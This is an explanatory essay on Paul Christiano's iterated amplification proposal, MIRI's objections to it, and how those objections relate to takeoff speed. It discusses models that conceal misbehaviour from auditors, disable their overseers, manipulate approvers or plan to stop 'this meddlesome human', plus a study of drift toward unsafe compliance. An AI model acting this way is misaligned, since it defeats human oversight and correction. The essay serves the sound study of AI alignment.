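# MIRI's objections to capability amplification and how far they depend on a discontinuous takeoff

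## The proposal, its critics and what a continuous takeoff means

Capability amplification is a proposal for building powerful artificial intelligence out of weaker systems that people already trust. Paul Christiano, who proposed it, would have many copies of a modest assistant work together on a question too hard for any one of them. He would then train a new model to do the group's work faster, replace the assistant with that model, and repeat the process. If the system is still trying to help the people who run it after every round, many rounds should produce a system that is both very capable and safe.

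Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained in 2018 why he expected capability amplification to fail. In 2021 he and Christiano argued again, at much greater length, about whether AI will become powerful smoothly or in a sudden leap. The two disputes are clearly related, but how much the first depends on the second is harder to settle, partly because "continuous" can mean at least three things here, and a person can accept one and doubt the others.

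### The two sides, and what they mean by alignment

Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models. He later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. At the time of the interview, in November 2026, Christiano headed the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board.

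Yudkowsky is the best-known researcher at MIRI, a non-profit institute in Berkeley, California, that began working on how to control smarter-than-human AI before today's large AI companies existed. In *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's position, Rob Bensinger and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like the current ones. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the same case to a wider public in a book published in September 2025. In an essay with the same title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed how the book had aged after a year.

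In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) judged the scheme unworkable without an aligned superintelligence to start from, but he also wrote that he was excited by Christiano's thinking and recommended giving him as much money as he could use. Their aims also differed. According to *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, AI Impacts' summary of a 2019 interview, Christiano wanted aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones. He saw MIRI as pursuing a less ambitious goal, a single narrow aligned AI that would not destroy the world.

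In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". Because the definition is about intent, an aligned assistant can still misread a contract or give bad advice. An unaligned one pursues aims that conflict with those of its operators. Christiano compared this to having ten bad employees for every human, doing nearly all the work that matters.

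The definition also keeps the goal fairly modest. According to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, the scheme is meant to produce systems that help as a large, competent human staff might, and that never try to kill or manipulate the people they work for. It is not guaranteed to produce assistants that can, for instance, prevent nuclear war or make centuries' worth of philosophical progress.

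### How iterated amplification works

Suppose a town councillor wants to know whether the town can open its library on Sundays next year without raising taxes. Her assistant is a program that can look up a figure, do a short sum or list things to check, but it would answer the whole question badly. So she breaks the question into ten subquestions, such as what Sunday staff would cost, what the heating would cost and how much of this year's budget is unspent, and gives each one to a separate copy of the assistant.

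Each of those ten copies splits its question into ten more. The copy working on staff costs asks, for example, how many people a shift needs, what the hourly wage is under the contract, and whether the rate is higher on Sundays. Another hundred copies answer these questions directly. Each of the ten copies then combines the replies it receives, and the councillor combines the ten results into an answer.

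One answer therefore takes 10 calls to the assistant at the upper level and 100 at the lower, or 110 in total. This step is called amplification, which means combining many calls to a weaker agent, or giving it more time, so that the whole can do more than a single call can. Decomposition means breaking the task into pieces that weaker agents can each understand and do. One of the main disputes is whether every hard task can be decomposed this way, as a library budget easily can.

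The calls may also need repeating, because assistants make mistakes. Zhu's FAQ describes reliability amplification, which combines agents that are right, say, 80 percent of the time into a group that is right far more often. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the copies err independently, a majority vote of three is right about 90 percent of the time and a vote of eleven about 99 percent. But putting every question to eleven copies turns 110 calls into 1,210.

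An AI service run this way could not compete. Christiano, replying in *Challenges*, thought a method even ten times slower than its rivals "almost totally doomed". The second step, distillation, therefore trains a faster model to reproduce what the slow amplified system does. The councillor and her assistants work through many budget questions, and the developers train a new model to go straight from question to answer in one call instead of 110.

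Iterated amplification repeats the two steps, and each round starts from the last distilled model. In the second round the councillor asks a bigger question, perhaps about the town's finances over ten years, and again uses ten copies and then a hundred. That is still 110 calls, but each of the hundred copies at the bottom now does the work of a whole first-round tree, so the second-round answer represents 11,110 calls to the original assistant. A third-round answer represents 1,111,110.

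Those figures assume, too generously, that distillation loses no capability. In Zhu's account, the distilled model is stronger than the assistant that began the round but much weaker than the amplified group. This loss is deliberate, because it leaves the group clever enough to check the model it has just trained. LessWrong's short reference entry *Iterated Amplification* accordingly describes building only "a slightly smarter and still aligned AI" each time.

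Christiano would use imitation mainly to start training the new model. He would also train it with rewards, question it about the reasons for its actions, and have other systems search for situations that could lead it to misbehave. Zhu also warns that people commonly misunderstand the whole scheme as running an assistant for longer, imitating the result, and repeating, much as the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero improved itself.

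The overseer is the person or system that judges and trains the next model. In the first round, the overseer is the councillor. Later it is the councillor together with a team of assistants, who do most of the inspection because she can no longer do it herself. The Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth*, an account for lay readers, describes this chain as people using System 1 to help them train System 2, and System 2 to help them train System 3.

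In a long chain like this, each link may pass on a slightly garbled version of what the people at the top wanted. Zhu accepts that this would happen if each round passed on only alignment. Christiano therefore aims for a sturdier property, which he calls corrigibility. A corrigible system accepts correction, keeps its operators informed and in charge, and asks when it is unsure what they would approve of. The term caused confusion from the start. In the comments under *Challenges*, one reader took it to mean only that an AI does not resist correction, and was puzzled that another used it for an AI that does nothing its overseer would disapprove of. The second reader admitted to conflating two ideas.

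### Takeoff, and the order of events

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted fast takeoff, a breakthrough within a small group, with slow takeoff, a continuous acceleration spread across many developers. He expected slow takeoff, and his test for it was whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, an ordinary rate for the world economy, doubling takes about 23 years.

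"Slow" is a relative and rather misleading term. Christiano told Filan in 2021 that he expected one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of the transition taking only a month. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, but you still would not want to ski down it. Believing that progress will be gradual also does not imply that superintelligence is far away. According to Patel, by November 2026 Christiano put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slowed development down.

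The order in which the documents in this dispute appeared matters for reading them. Yudkowsky and Christiano had an exchange on Facebook in 2017. Christiano published "Takeoff Speeds" on 24 February 2018. Yudkowsky wrote the text of *Challenges* on 16 March and published it on 19 May, with Christiano's replies inserted between his paragraphs. *Challenges* does not mention "Takeoff Speeds". Zhu's FAQ followed on 1 July, and Yudkowsky replied that month with a long comment giving his best guess at where he and Christiano disagreed.

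The argument about takeoff came three years later, in a series of chatroom conversations from late 2021 that MIRI published. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed "Takeoff Speeds" on 14 September and were still exchanging predictions about AI on 27 November. MIRI's index describes the two sides as "soft takeoff", a steady scaling-up of existing technology, and "hard takeoff", in which people discover by surprise how to build general AI and it very quickly becomes able to save or destroy the world. Only one of the index's summaries of the conversations mentions iterated amplification, in a line about the views of another participant, Richard Ngo. Anyone who reads the 2018 objections as a by-product of the 2021 disagreement has to infer much of the connection.

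### Three senses of continuity

Iterated amplification depends on continuity of training, meaning that each new model is only slightly more capable than the best trusted system available to oversee it. A chess coach can still correct a pupil who has become a little stronger than he is, especially if he can spend an hour on a move she made in a minute, but a beginner could not help her. In iterated amplification, the amplified group has the role of the coach with the extra time.

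In a comment under *Challenges*, Christiano wrote that even if amplification failed, a system nearly as smart as the one in training could guide the training. He objected that Yudkowsky and Soares tended to assume a huge gap in intelligence between the two. The jump he meant was between a model and its overseer, not in economic growth.

Economic effects fall under continuity of impact, which means that AI's effect on the world grows without sudden jumps. Christiano's four-year test measures this kind of continuity. Mobile phones had a continuous impact, because a few businesspeople carried them at first, then many did, and daily life changed over a couple of decades. A bridge to an island has a sudden impact even though its construction is gradual. Builders add steel for years while no traffic crosses, and then the bridge opens and the ferry loses its passengers at once.

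Continuity of generalization means that the traits that made a system safe at one level of ability still hold at the next. Gradual growth does not guarantee this. A puppy that has learned not to bite will usually grow into a dog that does not bite, but a family that raises a bear cub by hand would be foolish to count on a tame adult, even though the cub also gains only a little weight each week.

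As the bridge example shows, training can be continuous even when its impact is not. An AI company could train a hundred models in a row, each slightly better than the last and overseen by it, and release only the hundredth. People outside the company would then see a jump that its own engineers did not. This scenario is less far-fetched than it was in 2018. Christiano explained to Patel how a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

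The reverse can also happen. Thousands of firms might adopt AI at an even pace, so that output grows steadily, while one laboratory trains its next model with ten times the computing power and has the same staff check it with the same tools as before. The overseers would then face a model much more capable than they are, even though economic statistics would show nothing unusual.

The case of the bear matters most for the dispute over amplification, because the other two kinds of continuity can both hold in it. Suppose a model behaves well only because its overseers would catch it misbehaving, and each successor is slightly better at concealment. Eventually a model may arrive that could misbehave without being caught, and it would no longer have a reason to behave well. This can happen without any large step in training or any visible effect on the economy. Christiano hopes the overseer will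 improve quickly enough that no such model ever arrives. MIRI's conversations ended on a related worry, when Yudkowsky and the researcher Rohin Shah discussed why alignment might generalize less readily than capabilities, a question that applies to slow progress as well as fast.

On one reading, Yudkowsky's objections to amplification depend on his expectation of a sudden jump in AI capability, and someone who expects smooth progress can set most of them aside. On the other, the objections are separate from that expectation and need an answer however gradually AI improves. They concern whether difficult reasoning can be broken into pieces that weaker agents can understand, and what powerful optimization does inside a system whose parts are all aligned.

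## Christiano's case for carrying alignment forward in small steps

Christiano answers Yudkowsky's pessimism by arguing that if alignment advances in small steps, nobody has to align a superintelligence from scratch. The hardest problem at any moment is then to align a model slightly more capable than the best aligned one so far.

### The argument as an induction

Christiano set out this reasoning in March 2017 as an induction. A proof by induction shows that a property holds for the first item in a series, and that whenever it holds for one item it holds for the next, so it holds for every item. Here the items are successive models and the property is alignment, though Christiano's word at the time was "benign". He called the conclusion plausible and did not claim to have proved it.

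The first model has to be aligned, which should be feasible because it is weak. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* starts with something like a question-answering system that has learned from all of Wikipedia. Its developers can restrict it, for instance by limiting how long it reflects, so that it cannot do anything dangerous that its overseer would fail to recognise. Amplification then has to add ability without adding unaligned optimization, meaning search inside the system for outcomes its operators do not want. Critics doubt that a group of aligned agents is always aligned itself. Even if it is, distillation has to turn the slow group into a fast model without losing that alignment.

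The size of the step matters most in distillation, because the new model has to stay weaker than the group that checks it. For example, assistants with an ability of 10 (in made-up units) might form a group with an ability of 20, which then trains a new model with an ability of 15. The group can check the new model, although one of the old assistants could not do so alone.

The group is too slow to examine everything the new model does, so it audits a random sample and punishes deception very harshly. Zhu compares the model to a taxpayer who is 99 percent sure of getting away with evasion but does not dare try it because the government murders the families of those it catches. If the group audits 1 percent of outputs and never misses a deception it audits, the model should expect to lose more than it gains by cheating once the penalty exceeds 99 times the gain. But this only deters a model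 that expects to be punished if caught, so it would fail if a single unaudited answer could disable the auditors.

Christiano also argued that the last model in the series would be as capable as anything that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, can produce. This requires amplification to be able to get past every level of ability below the highest. If no group of weaker agents can get past some level, the series stops there, with a model that is safe but outcompeted. He also wanted the overhead to be small. In his example, making the training robust adds 10 percent. The developers consult the overseer once for every 10,000 calls to the model, and each consultation uses as many resources as 1,000 calls, which adds another 10 percent. He put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually work for reinforcement learning at "perhaps as high as 50%".

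Christiano himself pointed out weaknesses in this approach. Each agent may be benign only with high probability, and the chance of error might grow exponentially from round to round. Building a long series of separate models is also expensive, so he preferred to train a single model that keeps learning while copies of it help to judge its work. Developers can hold each separate model to a modest gain over the last, but he saw no straightforward way to do this with a single model. A single model might also settle into manipulating its own reward, and the manipulated reward would then favour more manipulation. One remedy is to consult an older copy of the model, which brings back part of the series he was trying to avoid.

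### The 2017 exchange

Yudkowsky opened the Facebook exchange that year with what he called an oversimplified version of the disagreement. As he told it, Christiano treats "learn this function" as a basic operation that machine learning can carry out faithfully, and asks how to combine many such operations into something aligned. Yudkowsky thought the operation itself would become deadly. He argued that a training process able to produce a predictor of complicated human judgments must be powerful enough to select among hypotheses the size of a human mind, and that it may select one with aims of its own.

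Yudkowsky's precedent was natural selection, which optimized genes for reproduction and accidentally produced humans, who want many other things. Researchers in this debate call such an unintended optimizer a daemon. Christiano might try to keep daemons in check by having a million predictors compete, but Yudkowsky expected this to need catastrophic amounts of data in theory and to fail in practice. He argued that once a hostile superintelligence is running anywhere inside the system, its makers have almost surely lost, so Christiano would never complete even one basic operation.

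Christiano called this a mostly correct picture, and he agreed that an arbitrarily large black box would kill the people who dealt with it. He was optimistic anyway, because humanity can build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before it tries to build one with an IQ of 200. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time, so he thought intelligence would "almost necessarily" rise continuously. He wanted to keep alignment as an invariant, a property that every step preserves, instead of injecting it abruptly into an extremely powerful system. The gap between the smartest aligned system available and the one in training would then always be quite small. He said this small gap did not make the problem easy, but he thought Yudkowsky had not properly accounted for it in his arguments.

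The claim about gradient descent is weaker than it may sound, because gradient descent makes frequent inspection possible but developers still have to carry it out. Each small adjustment usually changes a model's ability only slightly, but developers do not assemble a new overseer after each one. A model may go through a hundred thousand adjustments between two serious inspections, and the induction depends on how much the model has changed by the second.

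Buck Shlegeris, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then guessed how Yudkowsky would reply. He expected Yudkowsky to agree that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would help build the next one, but to say that nobody was likely to have it. In this imagined reply, even a very dumb aligned AI would have to come from a learning process powerful enough to contain daemons already. Imitating a long sequence of slightly smarter agents would also be slow, so without an unlikely amount of coordination, somebody else would build the IQ 200 system directly.

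Christiano replied that the first step uses a subhuman AI of the kind that already existed. He argued that anyone who thought this step impossible should be able to "stick their neck out today" by predicting either that nobody could align current systems or that current systems could not take part in amplification. He thought AlphaGo Zero had already removed much of the doubt about feasibility. He worried more about daemons and the possibility that no form of amplification preserves alignment.

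Shlegeris took up the invitation by giving the answer he expected from Yudkowsky, which was that current networks would not help much with human tasks unless developers added attention, memory and hierarchical planning. On this view, those additions would introduce the daemons, and networks without the additions would be too weak to use. Christiano replied that splitting a question into pieces was a relatively easy kind of amplification and could probably work with existing models. He again asked for a clear statement of what could not be done.

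Language models have since acquired attention and much more memory, and they routinely split up questions, so the first step has turned out to be more feasible than Shlegeris's guess implied. His other point is harder to check. The models useful for amplification do have the features he listed, but their skill at splitting questions doesn't show whether they contain daemons.

### From good average performance to a worst-case guarantee

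Most errors in machine learning are recoverable. If a model does badly on a new kind of case, its developers add such cases to the training data. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2018 that the harder problem is a rare failure in which the model acts to dismantle whatever was supposed to correct it. A model that behaves well 99.9 percent of the time is not safe if the remaining 0.1 percent includes a failure like that.

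He therefore wanted a guarantee that the system would perform well on average, and a separate guarantee that it would never work against its operators, even in the worst case. According to a reader's comment under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, the worst-case guarantee covers what the system is trying to do, while iterated amplification offers only the average-case guarantee for whether its actions turn out well, which depends on its competence.

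Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for an early design for digital money, questioned Christiano about this at length in the comments under Zhu's FAQ. The induction requires the amplified group to notice any bad optimization that distillation introduces into the new model. But the first guarantee is only that the group does well on average, so it may miss obscure cases. The second is that the group will not misbehave, which does not ensure that it can spot misbehaviour in others. Dai thought the argument needed a third guarantee, that the group can detect violations in any model the process might produce.

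Christiano's answer was to make detection itself the task. The group is told, roughly, to find an input on which the new model will behave malignly, if one exists. Suppose it succeeds nine times out of ten when there is such an input. The one-in-ten failure rate applies to the searches, not to the share of inputs on which the model misbehaves, and developers can search again. If the searches are independent, three in a row will fail one time in a thousand, and six in a row one time in a million. Each bad input that turns up goes into the training data. Repeating a search that works well on average could therefore make developers nearly certain about the model, which Christiano called the "magic" he wanted from a solution.

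Dai objected that "on average" means on average over many models, so a group could be bad at inspecting the current model and still have a good average if it were excellent at inspecting the others. Christiano replied that about half of the group's work would be checking the current model repeatedly as it changed, so a group that was bad at this would have a bad average. Dai then asked what happens if the group is right at 99 percent of training steps, since a malign model might appear at one of the others. Christiano suggested freezing a model that seemed good and testing it for much longer before relying on it.

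The two then discussed the mathematics behind these guarantees. It comes from online learning, the study of systems that keep learning as new cases arrive. Theorems in this field limit a system's total regret, which is how much worse it does over all the cases than the best model in some comparison set. In the theorem they discussed, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of cases, so after 10,000 cases the limit on average regret per case is a hundredth of what it was at the start.

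But the theorem does not limit when the errors occur. Dai pointed out that if a system has made 1,000 fewer errors than the limit allows, it can get the next 1,000 questions wrong without breaking the guarantee. A dozen searches that found nothing would then be inconclusive. Christiano accepted this and said that developers would have to search 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training. Dai also worried that the remaining allowed errors might occur after release, when AIs think far too fast for human feedback to keep up, and developers would have to fall behind their rivals or continue without it. Christiano agreed that this could happen. He thought it more likely than not that, if iterated amplification worked at all, humans could be left with only small, simple questions to answer, or none.

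Repeating the search for bad inputs makes it less likely that the group will miss one by chance, but helps much less when the whole group has a blind spot. The agents learn from scores that the amplified group itself gives them, so if the whole group overlooks some kind of bad input, no agent loses points for missing it, and the thousandth search will miss it as the first did. Christiano told Dai that "we are just screwed anyway" if the group cannot do the search, and his argument assumes that it can.

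In February 2018 Christiano had described how hard the search for failures might be. Suppose that finding the Nth way a model can fail takes 2 to the power N seconds. The 10th then takes 17 minutes, the 25th about a year and the 30th 34 years, but the 30th might turn up next week in the outside world, where far more happens than in any test. Christiano hoped that an overseer much smarter than the model, and able to examine its internal workings, would make the search easier. Another possibility was to pass a formal guarantee from one trusted model to the next. He thought such techniques were much more likely to work with a much smarter overseer, so his worst-case guarantee depends on continuity of training as much as the rest of the induction does.

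### When smaller steps help

Smaller steps are not necessarily safer overall, because more of them are needed and each is another chance to fail. A toy model, made up here for illustration and not used by Christiano or Yudkowsky, shows what determines whether they are safer.

Suppose a project has to climb 100 points of ability in steps of size g, which takes 100/g steps. A single failure ruins the project, and failures are independent. If the chance of failure at each step is p, the chance of reaching the top is (1 − p) to the power 100/g. If p is 1 percent for a one-point step, whether smaller steps improve the project's chances depends on how p changes as the steps shrink.

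| Chance of failure per step | Survival with steps of 1 point | Steps of 0.5 | Steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent, whatever the size | 37% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| Proportional to g | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Proportional to g squared | 37% | 61% | 90% |

A fixed risk per step makes small steps harmful. This assumption would be right if every distillation distorted the model's aims a little, however small the gain in ability. A risk proportional to g would fit dangers that arise at particular levels of ability, such as the level at which a model can first deceive its overseer, because the project has to pass those levels whatever the size of its steps. Small steps help only if halving the step size cuts the risk per step by more than half, as in the last row. That could happen if failures come mainly from models outwitting their overseers, and if even a modest lead for the overseer makes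 this very unlikely. Christiano did not put his case in these terms, but it depends on something like the last row being true.

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, under the title *Prize for probable problems*. One commenter, Eric Langlois, argued that each round loses some alignment, and loses more when the gain in ability is larger. He did not say how much more, which in the toy model determines whether small steps help. Another commenter doubted that even the first step would be safe, because alignment depends on what a system does in extreme situations, which are hard to test, and the new model might already differ from the old one there. Christiano replied that the model only needs to remain corrigible in such situations. He thought corrigibility was probably easy enough to learn, but was less confident that training could rule out catastrophic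 failures in unfamiliar conditions.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether smaller steps work better. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) had small models label chess puzzles and trained larger models on those labels. Training through a series of intermediate sizes worked better than going directly from small to large, especially for the largest models, but they concluded that this alone would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the opposite for a different training method. When each model learned from the next smaller one, the largest scored 76.8 percent, compared with 77.7 percent when it learned directly from the smallest. Longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones.

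Both of those experiments measured ability. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) tested honesty and found that strong models deceived a weak supervisor less when a model of intermediate strength was placed between them. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger alignment gains when supervisor and student are close in size, but the closer supervisor was also the better one, so the smaller gap may not explain the larger gains. In all four cases a weaker model taught a stronger one, whereas Christiano's overseer is supposed to be stronger than its student, so the results are only loose evidence about his scheme.

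The toy model's least realistic assumption may be that failures are independent. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, show how errors can instead build up. They trained a model to answer as it would have if given a harmless one-word prefix, such as "Excellent", then repeated the process, using each updated model as the teacher for the next update. The 20 training prompts were harmful requests, all of which the model at first refused or answered safely. Each update was tiny, but by the end one model's compliance rate on 440 separate unsafe questions had risen from 31 to 97 percent, and another's from 26 to 94 percent.

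They suspect that the extra word slightly shifts the first few words of each answer and that each round enlarges the shift. The effect grew with the size of the model and did not appear with a cue that told the model not to help. The experiment does not test Christiano's full scheme, because nobody oversaw the process, the teacher was no smarter than the student, and a simple audit would have caught a model that had begun to answer dangerous questions. But it does show that small steps from a safe starting point are not enough without something that corrects the drift. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists how such processes behave over long runs as an open question.

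Christiano hopes that the drift corrects itself. According to Zhu's FAQ, a somewhat corrigible system wants to become more corrigible, much as a cautious person wants to learn about more ways things can go wrong. Errors would then shrink from round to round, and a long series of rounds would be less dangerous than the toy model suggests. If corrigibility does not reinforce itself in this way, the errors may grow.

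### Yudkowsky's objection to recursion

In a long comment in July 2018, Yudkowsky gave a more general reason to distrust the induction. He was sceptical of any plan to cross a gap from A to Z by "weird recursions" that would not work equally well for going directly from A to Z. He compared such plans to trying to make an aeroplane by working out how to build birds, combining the birds into a platform, and combining platforms into larger ones, all without understanding aerodynamics. He also imagined voters electing representatives slightly smarter than themselves, who elect others slightly smarter again, and so on up to the top of the government. He doubted that this would get rid of corrupt politicians, because the chain doesn't help people who don't know how to make politicians answer to voters, and people who do know can manage without it.

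He applied the same reasoning to the first step. A person with an IQ of 100, he wrote, will not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. An AI that can build better aligned AIs must therefore already be quite smart, and gradient descent has to align it without help. On this view the induction has no safe starting point, because any agent weak enough to be safe could not build an aligned successor.

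The objection does not mention a sudden takeoff, and it would apply to a series of models that took fifty years to build. Yudkowsky combined it with a separate complaint about time. He understood the plan to allow about six months to get the recursion working, with rivals close behind, and he did not expect complicated ideas of this kind to work on the first try. Christiano answered that they would not have to, because developers could experiment for years on smaller systems whose failures were harmless. He compared the goal to a cryptography library, which takes a lot of work to get right but afterwards needs only larger security settings as computers get faster. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment would scale like this, and that Yudkowsky was more than 90 percent sure it would not.

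Christiano agreed with much of the objection to recursion. He wrote that any safe method of amplification could probably also produce a safe AI without amplification, though at enormous expense, and he called this "a great reason to think that amplification will be hard". He had made a similar concession under *Prize for probable problems*, where Langlois asked why anyone who could preserve a person's values through many rounds would not train those values into a powerful system at the start. Christiano replied that developers could indeed skip amplification if they could train an aligned agent without a more powerful one to oversee it. He therefore saw recursion as a way to make a safe but hopelessly slow method fast enough to compete, and did not expect it to supply missing knowledge of how to make a system safe.

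Gradual methods sometimes reach what nobody can reach directly. Toolmakers can produce a nearly perfect flat surface without a flat one to copy. They take three rough plates, compare them in pairs, scrape away the high spots and repeat. Two plates can match because one bulges where the other is hollow, but all three pairs match only if every plate is flat. The method works because each comparison exposes the errors that remain. Christiano needs an overseer that can expose a mind's remaining errors in the same way. He thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky was half about amplification and half about whether anything like gradient descent could ever provide a worst-case guarantee.

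## Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that a group can pursue an end that none of its members wants, and their disagreement about amplification starts from there. In *Challenges*, Yudkowsky wrote that getting from aligned parts to an aligned whole requires a further assumption, and that he did not know which one Christiano wanted to use.

### The reversed Chinese Room

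His argument reverses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who knows only English, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules the man returns answers that a fluent speaker might have written. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man runs one by following the rulebook and still understands no Chinese.

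Yudkowsky holds that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man inside does not, and he concluded that the man therefore can't make the room's answers reflect his own preferences. If a slip of paper asks what the room would like for dinner, the man can't keep fish out of the order even if he detests it, because he doesn't know which characters mean fish or even that the question is about food.

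If good people work through a program symbol by symbol, and the program plans a fraud, their good intentions do not affect the plan. Yudkowsky thought this would hold even if they could write a different symbol whenever they liked, because they could not tell which symbol to change. In his view, an agent's alignment covers only what the agent understands, so a group that understands something none of its members does will not inherit their good intentions on that subject.

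Yudkowsky expected amplification to produce groups like this. By his account, when he pressed Christiano to say what a large group would look like before distillation, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody having any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps not unfair.

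The one-day limit exists because training requires many examples of what a person would do, and nobody could collect enough of them if each took a month. Yudkowsky granted that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things. But as he understood the scheme, its workers might be less intelligent than the average person and would each last only a day. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever discover fire or invent the wheel.

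None of this arises in the library example, because the councillor can follow every branch of the tree and knows what each answer is for. The objection applies to tasks too hard for any member of the group to follow, which are the tasks people would want amplification for.

### From algebra to the Hessian

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that such a system could not pass. Yudkowsky imagined workers who know arithmetic at the start of the day and are bright enough to learn algebra by the end of it. He asked how any number of them, working one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimization.

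Hessian-free optimization trains a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers using both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. A full table of those changes, called the Hessian, would have a trillion entries for a network with a million such numbers, so the method calculates only the products of the Hessian with the vectors it needs, without writing out the table.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because no everyday comparison conveys it, though he admitted that the example was slightly out of date, since people had stopped using the method. Acceleration gives a beginner some feeling for a second derivative, but he did not think any metaphor would let someone without a real grasp of calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design. Even if such a metaphor existed, someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

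If some of the workers come to understand the mathematics, Christiano has to explain how they manage it in a day. If the group succeeds without anyone understanding it, each worker is like "an immortal dog" trained to operate a Turing machine, the simplest kind of general-purpose computer, and the intelligence is in the program that the workers run. The workers can't tell whether it is using Hessian-free optimization for good or for evil, so somebody must have aligned the program beforehand, which is the problem amplification was supposed to solve.

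Yudkowsky also considered a group that searches by trial and error for whatever its members will approve of. This search could produce clever results that nobody in the group could have designed. But if it became much smarter than the members, he expected it to find ways to manipulate them into approving its results.

### Go with and without a winner

Christiano's model for amplification was the Go program AlphaGo Zero, as he explained in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017). The program learns to predict which move it will eventually choose and which side will win. Before each move, it uses these predictions to guide 1,600 steps of tree search, which explores how the game might continue. It also trains the predictor to match the outcome of the search, so better predictions improve the search, and a better search gives the predictor better results to learn from.

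The guesser corresponds to the weak agent, the search amplifies it, and the training is distillation. Christiano did not want to use tree search outside Go, because he thought that using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He hoped that letting an agent "think longer" might preserve it.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out the exact measure of success that keeps AlphaGo on course: the rules of Go determine who has won, regardless of the program's own opinions. He contrasted AlphaGo with an imaginary recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself and chooses somewhat better moves when it spends more rounds on a position. A naive amplifier trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 rounds, runs it from there for another 200 rounds, trains a network to jump to that state, and keeps repeating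 the process.

Suppose the original network stops improving at some point, however long it runs. It may settle on a mediocre move or wander among several. Each round then trains the new network to reach the same mediocre moves faster, and no outside result corrects it. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the starting agent could become very smart just by thinking for long enough.

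Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people, including people who each have only a short time, to converge eventually on good enough answers. Commenters under his post on AlphaGo Zero pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game even if both players move at random. In reply, he granted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and he gave this as part of the reason for doing experiments.

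This is a substantial concession, because ordinary training by reward can also use an outside measure of success where one exists. Amplification is most needed for questions without such a measure, such as whether a plan would be good for the people it affects, and there it has to rely on the group's own judgement converging.

### Christiano's answer

Christiano denied ever arguing that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures inside a system, and a group that lacks them will not become misaligned just because it is large. But he accepted that aligned agents can collectively carry out unaligned optimization, and that the scheme is "back to square one" if they do.

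Christiano told Wei Dai in the comments under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." A person with good aims can work through a long calculation that serves bad ones, and so can a group. Dai took this to mean that amplification preserves alignment only together with another property that nobody had yet identified. Christiano replied that they could either look for such a property or change how the agents work together.

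One of Christiano's examples shows what such a change might involve. If an agent making toast for its user asks its helpers for the fastest way to do it, they may search through all possible plans, including ones the user would hate. Christiano would have the agent ask for the fastest way that keeps the user in control, or for each method along with its drawbacks. If an agent planning backwards from the goal reaches the step of making sure that "this meddlesome human" cannot stop it, it should notice that the step is bad.

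The toast example works because the bad step is in plain English. If the harm in a plan came from some property of a matrix, Yudkowsky's algebra students would see nothing to object to. So the example doesn't resolve his dilemma for any task whose steps the workers cannot understand.

The dilemma makes understanding sound more all-or-nothing than it is. Christiano told Dai that he wanted the group to build models of the world that people could understand, but that such a model could still include unexplained observations that one thing seems to follow another. An engineer can use a table of steel strengths properly without knowing why one alloy is stronger than another. Similarly, a worker might know what a mathematical method is for and how well it has done in tests without being able to derive it. But then the worker is trusting a record of past performance, which may not reveal what else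 the method is doing.

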